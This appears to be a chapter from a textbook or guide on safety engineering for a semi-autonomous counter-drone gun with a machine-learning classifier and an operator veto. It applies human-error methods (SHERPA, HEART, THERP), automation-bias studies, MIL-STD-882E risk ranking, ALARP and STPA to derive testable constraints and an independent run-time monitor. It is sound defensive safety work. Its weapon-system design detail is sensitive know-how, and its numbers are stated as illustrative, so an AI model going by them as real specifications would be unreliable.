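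For one recommendation from the gun's classifier, the analysis might look like this:

- Goal 0: Stop the gun from firing at anything except a hostile drone.
- Goal 1: Notice the recommendation.
- Goal 2: Identify the track.
  - 2.1: Call up the camera.
  - 2.2: Wait for the picture (10 s).
  - 2.3: Recognise the aircraft (5 s).
- Goal 3: Stop the engagement.
  - 3.1: Press the veto button.
  - 3.2: Check that the countdown has stopped.
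- Plan: Do 1, then 2. If the aircraft is not a hostile drone, do 3. Then return to 1.

The plan has no instruction for an operator whose countdown is about to end before the picture has arrived. A veto might let a drone through, but the gun fires if the operator does nothing. In the helicopter case, the operator waited for the picture. A team that writes down the plan has to decide what the operator should do before one faces the choice with a few seconds left.

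### Predicting errors with SHERPA

The systematic human error reduction and prediction approach (SHERPA), which Embrey developed in 1986 for the nuclear, oil and chemical industries, starts from a task analysis. Salmon, Stanton and Walker (2003) describe its eight steps in *Human Factors Design Methods Review*.

After the task analysis, analysts classify each bottom-level step as action, retrieval of information, checking, selection or communication. Each type has a coded list of error modes. For an action, these include mistiming it (A2), performing it on the wrong object (A6) and omitting it (A8). For each credible error, the analysts record the consequence, any later step at which the operator could recover, the probability (low, medium or high), and whether the consequence is critical. Finally, they propose changes to equipment, training, procedures or the organisation.

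Here are two of the gun operator's steps, with illustrative ratings:

| Step | Error mode | Description | Consequence | Recovery | Probability | Critical | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3 Recognise the aircraft (checking) | C1, check omitted | Operator accepts the drone label without looking at the picture | Gun fires at a helicopter | None | Medium | Yes | Show the picture beside the label |
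| 2.3 | C3, right check on wrong object | Operator studies a picture of the neighbouring track | Gun fires at a helicopter | None | Low | Yes | Print the track number on the picture |
| 2.3 | C5, check mistimed | Operator starts the check too late | Veto arrives after the firing sequence has started | None | High | Yes | Point the camera automatically |
| 3.1 Press the veto button (action) | A2, operation mistimed | Operator presses after the firing sequence has started | Gun ignores the veto | None | Medium | Yes | Accept vetoes until the first shot |
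| 3.1 | A6, right operation on wrong object | Operator vetoes the engagement of a drone next to the helicopter | Gun fires at the helicopter and lets the drone through | Step 3.2, if time remains | Low | Yes | Put a veto button beside each track |
| 3.1 | A8, operation omitted | Operator recognises a helicopter but turns to another alarm before pressing | Gun fires at the helicopter | None | Low | Yes | Keep the alarm sounding until the operator decides |

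The remedy for C5 is to start moving the camera when the radar first detects a track, without waiting for a request. The picture then arrives at 10 s, and the operator recognises the helicopter at 15 s, which is 5 s before the firing sequence starts in the ridge case. This change would have saved the helicopter without a better radar or classifier.

SHERPA's rule for rating the probability of an error works poorly for new designs. An error is rated low if nobody has known it to occur, medium if it has occurred before, and high if it occurs often. Taken literally, this gives a low rating to every error on a gun that has never been in service. Salmon and colleagues also allow expert judgement, so analysts have to base their ratings on similar consoles and state that they have done so.

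Salmon and colleagues call SHERPA the most promising method of its kind and cite a 1992 comparison in which it ranked first of six. But they find few validation studies across the field, and Stanton himself co-wrote some of those that favour SHERPA. Their worked example is programming a video recorder, and other applications include ticket and vending machines, which people can usually operate at their own pace. They also warn that different analysts often predict different errors for the same task, and that the same analyst may predict different errors on different days.

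SHERPA doesn't model how people think, so the table shows that the operator might accept a wrong label but not why. Another method in the review, task analysis for error identification (TAFEI), at least includes the machine's state. It suits the gun's hold and release modes because analysts map the operator's plan onto a diagram of the machine's states and look for actions that the machine permits but the task does not.

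### Three drones and 32 seconds

In the design case the operator has 32 s to veto an engagement, and each camera check takes 15 s. If several recommendations appear together, the operator can check

number of tracks = 32 / 15, rounded down = 2

Two checks take 30 s and three take 45 s. In a raid of three, the gun therefore fires on at least one track that nobody has checked, and a human supervises that engagement in name only. If one of the three tracks is a mislabelled helicopter and the operator picks tracks in random order, the helicopter goes unchecked one time in three.

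Automatic camera pointing saved the single helicopter but does not help here, because with one camera the checks end 15, 30 and 45 s after detection and the firing sequence starts at 40 s. A second camera helps because it can find the next track while the operator studies the previous one. If the operator requests both pictures when the recommendations appear, the first check ends after 15 s and the second after 20 s. The first camera has meanwhile moved to the third track, so the third check ends after 30 s, just in time.

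The spacing of recommendations matters as much as their number. An operator who works without pausing finishes check *n* after 15*n* seconds. If recommendations arrive *d* seconds apart, the deadline for track *n* is (*n* − 1)*d* + 32 seconds.

| Seconds between recommendations | Tracks checked before the first late one |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2 |
| 5 | 2 |
| 10 | 4 |
| 12 | 6 |
| 15 or more | No limit |

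The operator fails at the third drone when drones arrive at the same time, which is how an enemy would presumably send them. A trial with one drone every 15 s would suggest that the same operator can supervise any number of them.

The calculation also treats 15 s as fixed, though people vary. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) collects data on the spread of task times as well as on error rates. Suppose that the gun operator's checks average 15 s with a standard deviation of 4 s, and that their times are independent and normally distributed. Two checks then average 30 s with a standard deviation of about 5.7 s (4 × √2), and they take longer than the 32 s available about 36% of the time. An analyst who used only the average times would conclude that the operator "can handle two tracks", even though the operator would run out of time in more than a third of double raids. For a single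 track, the chance of an overrun is negligible.

### Putting a number on error

Of the methods for estimating error probabilities, the human error assessment and reduction technique (HEART) is among the simplest. Williams proposed it in 1985 while working for Britain's Central Electricity Generating Board. Bell and Holroyd (2009), in *Review of human reliability assessment methods*, set out the procedure. The analyst picks one of nine generic task types, each with a nominal error rate. Then the analyst chooses from 38 error-producing conditions, such as inexperience or shortage of time. Each has a multiplier for its worst case, and the analyst judges what share of that worst case applies:

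error rate = nominal rate × [(multiplier − 1) × share of effect + 1]

Suppose the gun's analysts choose a nominal rate of 0.02 for the operator's task. Time pressure has a multiplier of 11, and they judge that 40% of its full effect applies:

0.02 × [(11 − 1) × 0.4 + 1] = 0.02 × 5 = 0.1

This agrees with the figure in the fault tree, but an analyst could easily produce that agreement by adjusting the inputs. A share of 0.2 would give 0.06, and a share of 0.8 would give 0.18. The choice of task type matters more. HEART has a type for restoring or changing the state of a system by following procedures, with some checking, and its nominal rate is 0.003. An analyst who thought this type described the veto would get 0.015.

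If several conditions apply, the analyst multiplies their effects together. Bell and Holroyd give an example in which inexperience, a technique opposite to the usual one and a misjudged risk raise a nominal 0.003 to 0.11. The product can even exceed 1. An operator who is wholly new to the task (multiplier 17) and under full time pressure would have an error rate of 0.02 × 17 × 11 = 3.74, which is impossible, so the rules cap it at 1. SPAR-H, a simplified method developed for the US nuclear regulator, has a neater correction. If *p* is the nominal rate and *m* the combined multiplier:

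error rate = *pm* / [*p*(*m* − 1) + 1]

This gives 0.79 for the untrained operator. For the trained operator, with *m* = 5, it gives 0.093, so the correction makes little difference in the ordinary case.

HEART has had more testing than most such methods. In a 1997 study, 30 practitioners each estimated the error rates of 30 tasks whose true rates the researchers knew. Ten used HEART and the others used one of two rival methods. Estimates and true rates correlated significantly for all three methods, and none was clearly best. This is respectable evidence that practitioners can tell error-prone tasks from safe ones, but weaker evidence for the accuracy of any single estimate, because estimates can correlate well with the true rates and still all be too low.

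Bell and Holroyd list several weaknesses of the method. Two assessors can reach very different results for the same task, and the share of effect is a matter of opinion. Analysts may count a condition twice, for instance by choosing a task type that already assumes haste and then adding time pressure. There is also no rule for how finely to divide a task. If "identify and veto" is treated as one task with an error rate of 0.1, the estimated chance of operator failure is 10%. If an analyst splits the same work into two tasks, each with an error rate of 0.1, the estimate rises to 19% (1 − 0.9²).

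Bell and Williams (2016) checked HEART against newer research in *Consolidation of the HEART Human Reliability Assessment Principles*. They screened some 25,000 papers and other sources and found 180 that met their criteria. They kept 32 of the 38 conditions unchanged, revised six and added two. They still estimate that time pressure has an effect of a factor of about 11. However, they kept a condition if new evidence supported it or if they found nothing to contradict it, so the newer research does not necessarily confirm every unchanged condition.

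### When the machine and the operator err together

The joint probability of 0.002 in the fault tree (0.02 × 0.1) holds only if the classifier's errors and the operator's are independent. The ridge is one reason to doubt that, and there are two others. A helicopter seen nose-on may be hard for a person to recognise too. The operator also reads the drone label before seeing the picture, so the classifier's error can cause the operator's.

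HEART has no way to account for dependence between human errors, but an older method, the technique for human error rate prediction (THERP), does. Swain and Guttmann's 1983 handbook sets it out for nuclear power plants. THERP has five levels of dependence between one error and the next, and analysts choose a level by considering how closely the two tasks are related in function, place and time. The handbook gives a formula for converting the second task's error rate on its own into its error rate after the first task has failed.

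Here the first error is the classifier's, so the gun's analysts can use the rule only by analogy. With *k* = 0.1:

| Dependence | Formula | Missed vetoes after a false label | Both errors together | Firings per 1,000 harmless tracks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | *k* | 0.10 | 0.002 | 2 |
| Low | (1 + 19*k*)/20 | 0.145 | 0.0029 | 2.9 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6*k*)/7 | 0.23 | 0.0046 | 4.6 |
| High | (1 + *k*)/2 | 0.55 | 0.011 | 11 |
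| Complete | 1 | 1 | 0.02 | 20 |

High dependence seems a fair assumption for an operator who sees the label first and has little time. The gun would then fire at 11 of every 1,000 harmless tracks, more than five times the fault tree's estimate.

Under the formula for high dependence, if better training cut the operator's own error rate from 0.1 to 0.01, the missed-veto rate would fall only from 0.55 to 0.505. Reducing the dependence from high to low, with no change in training, would lower it to 0.145. Money might therefore be better spent on giving the operator a second source of information, such as the flight schedule, than on a longer course.

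All this rests on weights that nobody derived from data. Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, point out that the handbook gave no documented basis for them and recommended revising them later, yet analysts have used them unchanged for over four decades. They write all five formulas as one:

error rate after a failure = *a* + (1 − *a*)*k*

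where *a* is the degree of dependence, from 0 to 1. High dependence is *a* = 0.5. They then estimated *a* for eight pairs of actions by student operators who were starting up a simulated nuclear plant, and got values from about 0.2 to 1. At the gun, those extremes would put the joint error rate anywhere from 0.0056 to 0.02.

Yang and Park call the analysis preliminary, and it rests on very little data. Each value comes from 12 to 16 trials, and both actions failed in only one or two of them. The paper tabulates only pairs of actions that failed together at least once, which probably inflates the estimates. Professional operators made too few errors on the simulator for their data to be useful. Still, the results do not support assuming independence by default.

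### Too much trust and too little

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, is one way a wrong label leads to a missed veto. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) describes two experiments on a task similar to the gun operator's. Participants in a simulation distinguished enemy combatants from civilians and decided whether to kill. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random. When it disagreed, participants usually reversed their judgement, and their performance fell substantially. They were also more confident when the robot agreed with them than when it disagreed.

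The participants changed their minds even though they had decided before seeing the machine's answer, which casts doubt on the popular remedy of having operators decide first. For the gun, it might work better to let the first veto stand and not repeat the drone label afterwards. The participants were not professional operators and the advice was random, so the experiments do not show how trained soldiers would behave with a machine whose record they know.

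Background knowledge of AI seems to affect how much people rely on it, but the relationship is not linear. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Horowitz and Kahn gave an identification task with a national security setting to 9,000 adults in nine countries. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to relying on it. Automation bias appeared among those with a little knowledge and levelled off among those with the most. A short familiarisation course could conceivably move an operator from the first group to the second, which is a reason to test operators after training as well as before.

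Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, compared people doing a simulated flight task with and without a computer that monitored the instruments. The computer was very reliable but not perfect. People who had it did worse on the monitoring task than people who didn't. They missed events that it failed to flag, and followed its advice even when other, fully reliable instruments contradicted it.

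Operators can also trust a reliable machine too little. In *The role of trust in automation reliance* (2003), Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues had students look for a camouflaged soldier in pictures of terrain with the help of an automated aid. The students trusted the aid at first, but after seeing it make mistakes, they distrusted even reliable versions. The gun's operator sees mistakes often, since about two thirds of the recommendations are wrong.

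People may expect different things from different kinds of machine. Cooke, in *Expanding Human Response to Automation Failures to Sociotechnical Systems*, describes a 2021 experiment by Demir and colleagues in which crews of three took reconnaissance photographs from a simulated drone. One crew member was a researcher posing as an autonomous agent. When a display failed, the two real participants worked around it by passing each other the missing information. When the "agent" misunderstood a request, they could only keep repeating it, and in many cases they gave up and lost the photograph. Some, though Cooke does not say how many, decided that the fault must be their own because they thought the AI ought to know the task better than a beginner. A new gun operator who doubts a label could easily reason the same way.

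*Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Puscas, 2022), a UNIDIR study, treats over-trust and under-trust as inherent risks that machine learning makes worse. A single trust score is therefore of little use. Analysts need to measure separately how often the operator accepts a wrong recommendation and how often they reject a right one. If a system raises 9.5 true and 19.8 false alarms per 1,000 tracks, an operator who gets each kind wrong 10% of the time lets the gun fire at about two harmless tracks and lets about one drone through. An operator who vetoes every alarm lets all 9.5 drones through but endangers nobody in the air. A questionnaire might describe the second operator as "cautious", which would hide the missed drones.

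### Do explanations and confidence displays help?

Explanations can increase misplaced trust, although designers often propose to cure it by having the screen explain the machine's answer. When Dzindolet and colleagues gave students a simple explanation of why an automated aid might make mistakes, the students trusted and relied on the aid more, even when it did not deserve it. Explaining why a machine makes errors can make those errors seem excusable.

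Explanations also take time to read. If the gun's screen displayed the features behind each label and the operator spent 5 s on them, each check would take 20 s instead of 15 s. Two checks would take 40 s, so the operator could handle only one track in the 32 s available. Puscas argues more generally that efforts to make AI more transparent are important but add complexity, which can compromise human control. Detailed explanations are probably more useful in training and after an engagement than during the countdown.

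A confidence figure is quicker to read, but it has to be accurate in the cases that matter, such as low, nose-on helicopters. If the classifier is 97% confident that such a helicopter is a drone, displaying the figure makes the operator less likely to check, so the operator's errors become more dependent on the classifier's. Before adding the display, the team should measure how often the classifier is correct on tracks to which it assigns 90% confidence or more, both overall and for low, nose-on helicopters alone. If the figure proves unreliable, the screen is better without it. The camera picture and the flight schedule have an advantage over both kinds of display because they don't come from the classifier.

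### From the control room to combat

HEART has spread well beyond nuclear power, to chemicals, aviation, rail and medicine, and Bell and Williams insist that it is not specific to any industry. It is harder to apply to combat, because their condition for a hostile environment stops at 75% of "health or life-threatening severity", and an operator under attack is well beyond that limit. They raised the condition's multiplier from 1.15 to 2, partly because of an experiment that compared people's accuracy at 25 °C and 10 °C.

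The multiplier for stress is not much better supported. Bell and Williams raised it from 1.3 to 2 on the basis of a few studies, including one in which more anxious people made 2.2 times as many errors as less anxious ones. They add that other research could justify a higher figure, but they cannot say how much higher. HEART also treats each unnecessary team member as a source of error, which could include a second operator. Bell and Williams raised that multiplier from 1.03 to 1.2, but the only newer study they found concerned learner drivers, who failed their test more often when another candidate was in the car.

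A less obvious difficulty is that Bell and Williams, to keep their evidence clean, excluded studies that recorded reaction times instead of errors. That was reasonable for their purpose. A control room operator can often take an extra 3 s without causing harm, but the gun operator's most likely failure is a correct veto that comes 3 s late.

For these reasons, the estimate of 0.1 for a missed veto is best used to compare designs, such as one camera versus two, not to forecast how many helicopters the gun will hit. Trials with real operators can replace it with a measured rate, at least for the conditions the trials reproduce.

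No table of error rates accounts for an opponent who chooses the conditions. One of the two conditions that Bell and Williams added is time of day, which multiplies the error rate by 2.4 between the best hour, around 16:00, and the worst, around 03:00. An operator with an error rate of 0.1 at 16:00 would have a rate of 0.24 at 03:00. Emergencies in a power plant don't depend on how tired the night shift is, so an average over the day may be good enough there. An enemy who has watched the base for a week can send three drones at 03:00, when the higher rate would apply.

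## Ranking the risks and writing safety constraints

The earlier analyses gave the gun's team a long list of broken parts, late vetoes, expired holds and misread labels. The team cannot fix everything at once, so it ranks the risks and decides how thoroughly to check the software behind them. It then turns its findings into constraints that a tester can check.

### The US risk matrix

American programmes rank risks under the Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), better known as MIL-STD-882E. Analysts give each possible accident one of four severity categories. Catastrophic means a death, a permanent total disability or a loss of at least $10 million. Critical covers permanent partial disability, three or more people in hospital, or a loss of at least $1 million. Marginal means lost working days or at least $100,000, and anything less is negligible. The analysts then choose a probability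 level and look up the combination:

| Severity | Frequent (A) or probable (B) | Occasional (C) | Remote (D) | Improbable (E) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Critical | High | Serious | Medium | Medium |
| Marginal | Serious | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Negligible | Medium | Low | Low | Low |

A sixth level, F, is for hazards that no longer exist, and training or warnings cannot move a hazard there. As long as the gun could shoot down a helicopter, the risk is at least Medium.

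A risk's rank determines who may accept it. Under Pentagon acquisition rules, a service's top acquisition official accepts High risks, the executive in charge of a group of programmes accepts Serious ones, and the programme manager accepts the rest. A user representative must agree before anyone accepts a High or Serious risk. Local rules can differ. For example, a May 2026 U.S. Air Force supplement lets the commander of its Arnold test complex accept High risks there without consulting anyone outside, if two higher safety offices are notified within five working days.

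The unit used to measure probability can change the risk level. Suppose the team improves the gun until it fires at only one in 10,000 approaching helicopters, and the base has 40 approaches a month for 20 years. The probability per approach is 0.0001, which is "remote" on the standard's example scale, so the risk is Serious. But over its life the gun will face 9,600 approaches and can be expected to fire at about one helicopter. That fits the definition of "occasional", so the risk is High and needs a more senior signature. Programmes have to document their numerical definitions of probability, and a reviewer should read those before looking at the matrix.

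Revision E was still in force in May 2026, since the Air Force supplement cites it. The Pentagon issued a first change to it in September 2023, which made reducing civilian harm an aim of safety reviews, according to slides published by the NDIA, a defence industry association. DeLuca and Vega (2024) reported in *MIL-STD-882E* that a working group had found 62 gaps in the standard. The group could recommend issuing a revision F, cancelling the standard or adopting a civilian one.

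### The British test

British law instead requires employers to reduce risks as far as is reasonably practicable, and the UK Ministry of Defence likewise expects risks to be tolerable and "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. The usual interpretation comes from a 1949 court case about a miner who died when an unsupported part of a mine roadway collapsed. An employer must take a precaution unless the money, time and trouble it requires are grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes.

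Suppose a second camera for the gun costs £300,000 and would prevent 0.1 deaths on average over the gun's life. British government departments value preventing a death at roughly £2 million, which makes the benefit about £200,000. The camera would fail an ordinary cost-benefit analysis. Under the British test, the team would probably have to buy it, because a cost 1.5 times the benefit is hardly grossly disproportionate, though the law sets no fixed ratio.

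The two approaches overlap, since the US standard also calls for the lowest acceptable risk within the limits of cost, schedule and performance. But a US programme manager can formally accept a Medium risk as it stands, while a British one has to show that no reasonable precaution remains. The British test is stricter about inexpensive improvements, but it is harder to apply to a weapon than to an underground mine. Unlike supporting a mine roof, many precautions on the gun let some drones through, and the team has to count those drones as a drawback of the precaution.

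### Grading software by how much it controls

The matrix requires a probability, which analysts can rarely estimate credibly for software. The Department of Defense explains in the standard that most software is written for one application, so, unlike a valve, it has no historical failure rate. Analysts instead combine the severity of the worst outcome with a software control category, which grades how far the software acts without a person or another device able to intervene. This gives a criticality index, which determines how rigorously the team must analyse and test the software.

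For software that could contribute to a death, the rules work out as follows:

| Control category | What the software does | Index | Analysis required, on top of in-depth safety testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, autonomous | Controls hazardous hardware with no possibility of safe intervention | 1 | Requirements, architecture, design and code |
| 2, semi-autonomous | Leaves time for independent safety mechanisms, or displays information on which an operator must act at once | 1 | Requirements, architecture, design and code |
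| 3, redundant fault tolerant | Issues commands that a person or device must complete, with several independent protections | 2 | Requirements, architecture and design |
| 4, influential | Informs decisions, but no operator action is needed to avoid an accident | 3 | Requirements and architecture |
| 5, no safety impact | Neither controls hazardous hardware nor provides safety information | 5 | None, and no safety testing |

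The index describes the work required, not the level of risk. A team that skips the work must record the software's contribution to risk as High for index 1 or Serious for index 2. The programme manager then either pays for the missing work or asks for formal acceptance of that risk.

### What "operator-approved" does to the gun

A supplier who calls the gun "operator-approved" could claim category 3 for its fire-control software by arguing that a person completes each command. The index would change from 1 to 2, and the supplier would no longer have to analyse the code. The supplier could go further by arguing that the classifier only informs the operator, then claim category 4 and skip the design analysis as well.

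Neither claim fits the definitions. Category 4 requires that no operator action is needed to avoid an accident, but this gun fires unless the operator acts. Category 3 requires a person or device to complete the command, but here the countdown completes it. Category 3 also assumes that the protections can respond in time, but a fast drone or the ridge can leave the operator less than the 15 s needed for a camera check.

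The classifier and fire-control software therefore belong in category 2 at best, and in category 1 wherever the operator cannot finish the check. For a risk of death both categories give index 1, so the team doesn't need to argue about which one applies. The boundary with category 3 matters more, because moving the software into that category would save money.

Changing the gun so that it fires only on a positive order would reduce its autonomy, but this change alone would not be enough for category 3, which needs several independent protections. An operator with only 2 s to respond, as with a drone at 100 m/s, would either let the drone through or press the button without looking, in which case requiring the order would add no protection.

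### Learned functions and the missing guidance

MIL-STD-882E contains no guidance on machine learning. *Determining Safety Risks for Artificial Intelligence/ Machine Learning (AI/ML) Enabled Systems* (Green, 2023) describes a January 2021 Air Force draft of revision F. The draft's cover letter called the existing text "woefully lacking" on machine learning. The draft had a criticality matrix for AI, but it was unfinished.

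The most specific advice comes from a Navy-funded paper, *Functional Hazard Analysis and Subsystem Hazard Analysis of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Functions* (Nagy and Sivapragasam, 2021), which finds that severity, control category and index apply to a learned function exactly as they do to any other. However, index 1 requires analysis of the code, typically by checking that tests exercise every condition in every decision. A neural network's behaviour lies mostly in millions of learned numbers, so a team could test every line of the program and learn little about what the network will do. The paper concludes that completing the full set of tasks would probably be impossible.

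Its remedy is to give learned functions less control. Developers first justify using machine learning at all, since conventional code may be enough. They then document whether a person or conventional hardware and software could check the result, aiming for category 3. If no check is possible, they must describe the technique's weaknesses, where the training data came from and whether outsiders will review them.

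This advice is good when the check is a device that works independently of the classifier, but risky when the check is a person, whose authority may be only nominal. Category 3 does not remove the technical problem either, since index 2 still requires analysis of the design. Nagy and Sivapragasam ask what it means to analyse the design of a network that its developers only partly understand.

Other guidance is partial. Green mentions fourteen tasks that Nagy developed for learned functions, covering requirements, architecture, algorithm design, code and testing. The Pentagon's research and engineering office, OUSD(R&E), publishes safety precepts for unmanned systems that cover AI and the human–machine interface, according to its *DoD Releases Updated Unmanned System Safety Engineering Precepts Guide for DoD Acquisition*. Mutuel (2024), of the Army's Aviation and Missile Command, writes in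 *Adapted Risk Assessment for Safety Certification of AI-Enabled Mission Software Applications* that current requirements are "likely not adapted" to AI. Her office had begun revising its criteria for software control and rigour. A team can therefore assign the gun's classifier an index today, but it will have to negotiate with its reviewers over what counts as completing the work that index requires.

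### Remedies in order of preference

Once the team knows which risks come first, it looks for remedies. The US standard lists five kinds in decreasing order of effectiveness, and for the gun they might be these:

1. Eliminate the hazard: defend the base with jammers, which cannot shoot down a helicopter, though they may bring hazards of their own.
2. Alter the design to reduce the risk: give the gun two cameras, or make it accept vetoes until the first shot.
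3. Add engineered features that interrupt the accident: block firing in the direction of the helicopter corridor.
4. Add warnings: sound an alarm when a friendly flight is due.
5. Use signs, procedures, training and protective equipment: teach operators to veto first and identify later.

"The operator will monitor the system" is a procedure, so it belongs in the last group. The Department of Defense says teams should avoid relying on that group alone for catastrophic and critical hazards.

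If nine in ten helicopters keep to the corridor, blocking fire in that direction cuts the expected number of helicopters hit by about nine tenths, at any hour and with any operator. Relying on training instead, even if it were perfect, would cut that number by only about a tenth, because under the high dependence assumed earlier, missed vetoes would fall only from 55% to 50%.

A monitoring requirement is tempting when a design is nearly finished because it appears to add no cost. But testers cannot check it, because "monitor" does not specify a time limit, an action or a result that would count as failure.

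### Five constraints for the gun

A usable safety constraint names the part of the system responsible, the condition, the limit and a result that a tester can observe. The joint software safety authorities of the US services, in JS-SSA's *Software System Safety Implementation Process and Tasks Supporting MIL-STD-882E* (2018), have teams tag each safety requirement and define how they will verify it. These five come from the gun's earlier analyses, with illustrative limits:

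| Subject | Constraint | Finding behind it | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firing sector | The gun must never fire while its barrel points between bearings 075° and 125° | Helicopters often get a drone label | Order fire while the gun turns through the sector at full speed; count the shots |
| Age of identification data | The gun must not fire a shot if the last sensor reading that confirmed the drone label is more than 2 s old | The radar can lose a track and confuse it with another | Freeze the sensor data during an engagement; time the last shot |
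| Simultaneous tracks | The software must never run more than one countdown at a time; any other track needs an explicit order to fire | The operator runs out of time in a raid | Present one, two, three and ten tracks together |
| Lost communications | If the gun receives no valid signal from the console for 1 s, it must stop firing and enter hold mode | A cut link blocks the veto, and the gun fires when no veto arrives | Cut the link at each stage of an engagement |
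| Hold fire | The gun must fire no shot more than 0.5 s after the operator presses "hold fire" | Correct commands can arrive too late | Press "hold fire" at random moments; record the longest delay |

Each limit needs a derivation, or nobody will know later whether it is safe to change it. The helicopter corridor runs from 080° to 120°. The gun turns at 60° per second and its firing circuit takes 0.05 s to open, so the barrel can move 3° after the order to stop. Another 2° covers errors in measuring the bearing, so the margin is 5° on each side of the corridor.

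The 2 s limit for identification data is based on a case in which two aircraft 300 m apart fly towards each other, each at 50 m/s. They pass after 3 s, and the radar might then attach the drone label to the wrong aircraft. If the classifier rechecks each label once a second after its first 8 s, the gun can tolerate one missed check.

The limit is one countdown because, in the earlier timing estimate, an operator with one camera too often ran out of time on a second check.

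The half second allowed for "hold fire" is divided among suppliers: 0.1 s for the console, 0.2 s for the link, 0.1 s for the software and 0.05 s for the firing circuit, leaving a margin of 0.05 s. A gun that fires ten rounds a second can still fire about five rounds in that half second, and the command cannot stop rounds already in the air.

### Monitors that enforce the limits

It is safer to put these rules in an independent run-time monitor than in the fire-control software, where a fault might also break the rules. The monitor is a small separate device that checks each command against fixed limits while the system runs and blocks any that exceed them. On the gun, it would sit between the software and the firing circuit.

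All five constraints depend on bearings, clocks, counts and signals, so the monitor does not need to recognise a helicopter. Conventional code can handle these inputs in a few hundred lines, and engineers can analyse that code as thoroughly as index 1 demands, which they cannot do for the classifier. The monitor also provides the most defensible argument for a lower control category, because it acts within milliseconds and does not read the drone label.

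The US Air Force has flown such a device in its F-16 fighters since 2014. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a stored map of the terrain. If the pilot is about to run out of time to avoid the ground, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up, then hands control back. In 2016 it recovered an F-16 over Arizona after a trainee pilot passed out in a hard turn. The designers made it wait until almost the last moment so it would not interfere with normal flying, since pilots would switch off a system that kept taking over.

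That example supports monitors in general better than it supports the gun's, because the system supervises a human pilot and mountains have fixed, mapped positions. The gun's monitor can keep the barrel out of a corridor, but it cannot stop the gun from hitting a helicopter that has strayed from the corridor and recently been labelled a drone. The monitor also has to be independent of the fire-control software in practice. If both read the barrel's bearing from the same sensor, a fault in that sensor can defeat both.

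### Ranking the results of STPA

The five constraints cover only part of what STPA produces. A detailed analysis can yield hundreds or thousands of unsafe control actions and loss scenarios, and the method has no built-in way to rank them. Berger (2024), in *STPA Guide*, written for the Finnish research centre VTT, recommends an adapted risk priority number. Analysts score an unsafe control action from 1 to 5 on three criteria and multiply:

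score of unsafe control action = severity × time available to respond × strength of knowledge

High numbers are bad throughout, so a 5 for time means that there is very little of it, and a 5 for knowledge means that the analysts know very little. They drop the low scorers and look for loss scenarios only for the rest. Each scenario gets its own score:

score of scenario = score of unsafe control action × likelihood × strength of knowledge about the scenario

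An operator's failure to hold fire as a helicopter approaches under a drone label scores 5 for severity, 4 for time and 2 for knowledge, which multiply to 40. The scenario in which a hold expires unnoticed scores 3 for likelihood and 2 for knowledge, which brings the total to 240 (40 × 3 × 2). The scenario in which an enemy sends a false "hold active" message scores 1 for likelihood and 5 for knowledge, for a total of 200 (40 × 1 × 5). The false message ranks almost as high, although the team thinks it unlikely, because the team knows so little about it. This is sensible because it directs effort towards learning more.

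The screening step is less sensible. A command that could kill, but leaves plenty of time and is well understood, scores 5 × 1 × 1 = 5. A harmless command that happens fast and is poorly understood scores 1 × 5 × 5 = 25. A team that removes the lowest scores first would drop the deadly command before looking for its causes, which might have changed its scores. The gun's team should keep every unsafe control action that can lead to a death and use the scores only to decide which to study first.

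Berger found that scoring shifts the work to estimating the criteria without reducing it, and that system experts have to be closely involved in deciding what to drop. She sees the main benefit later, when a team uses the results to set constraints or change the design.

### Tracing a constraint to its origin and its test

Teams also need to know why each constraint exists. Berger illustrates this with a table that runs backwards from a loss scenario for a self-driving work machine to the loss itself. The same chain for the gun's expiring hold, extended forwards to a test, looks like this:

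| Link | Entry |
|---|---|
| Loss | L2: loss of a friendly or civilian aircraft |
| Hazard | H1: the gun system selects a friendly or civilian aircraft as a target |
| System constraint | The gun system must not select such an aircraft as a target |
| Unsafe control action | Operator does not hold fire when a helicopter approaches under a drone label and the gun is in release mode |
| Loss scenario | The hold expires and the operator does not notice |
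| Software constraint | The software must never switch from hold to release unless the operator orders it |
| Test | Leave the gun on hold for 24 hours, restart the software and interrupt the power; the gun must stay on hold |

Engineers can follow the chain down from each hazard to check that it ends in a test, or up from a proposed change to see what the change would put at risk. For example, an engineer who wants to restore the 10-minute expiry for convenience can see that doing so would endanger a helicopter. JS-SSA also has teams trace each requirement to the design and the finished software.

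It helps to record the assumptions behind each number. If the chain for the single countdown includes a 15 s camera check, a team that buys a slower camera can find every limit it has to recalculate. Under the US standard, programmes keep hazards, remedies, evidence and accepted risks in a tracking system open to both contractor and government. The choice of tool also matters. Berger reports that ordinary spreadsheet and drawing programs made tracing harder.

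Mutuel fits STPA into the US process in much the same way, using loss scenarios to generate requirements and test cases. Her office tried it on a planned family of Army helicopters and drones and found missing interfaces. She calls such analyses one approach "but not a complete solution".

### When constraints conflict

Each of the five constraints can stop the gun from firing at a real drone. The US standard warns that remedies designed for one discipline alone can create hazards in another. Teams therefore check the constraints against one another as well as individually.

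Some conflicts are technical. If the link fails just as the operator presses "hold fire", the gun may keep firing for 1 s, twice the permitted time. Shortening the limit for lost communications to 0.5 s fixes that but makes the gun react to briefer dropouts. Each dropout then puts the gun on hold until an operator releases it, because the software is not allowed to. On a poor radio link, the gun could spend much of the night on hold.

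Other conflicts concern the gun's purpose. Suppose the link is down 1% of the time. In a month with 1,000 tracks, 10 of them hostile, about 10 tracks would arrive while nobody could veto an engagement. A gun that kept firing during these outages would engage about twice as many harmless tracks as drones (0.2 versus 0.1 a month). If 100 of the 1,000 tracks were hostile, it would engage about 0.95 drones and 0.18 harmless tracks a month, and holding fire would seem to be the wrong choice.

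Links fail more often when an enemy is jamming them, so a lost link is a sign of attack, which favours firing. But an enemy who knows that the gun fires without a link could jam it when a helicopter is due, causing the gun to fire on the helicopter. Holding fire is the better default for this base, together with a buried cable to make losing the link less likely and keeping the base's jammers able to operate while the gun is on hold.

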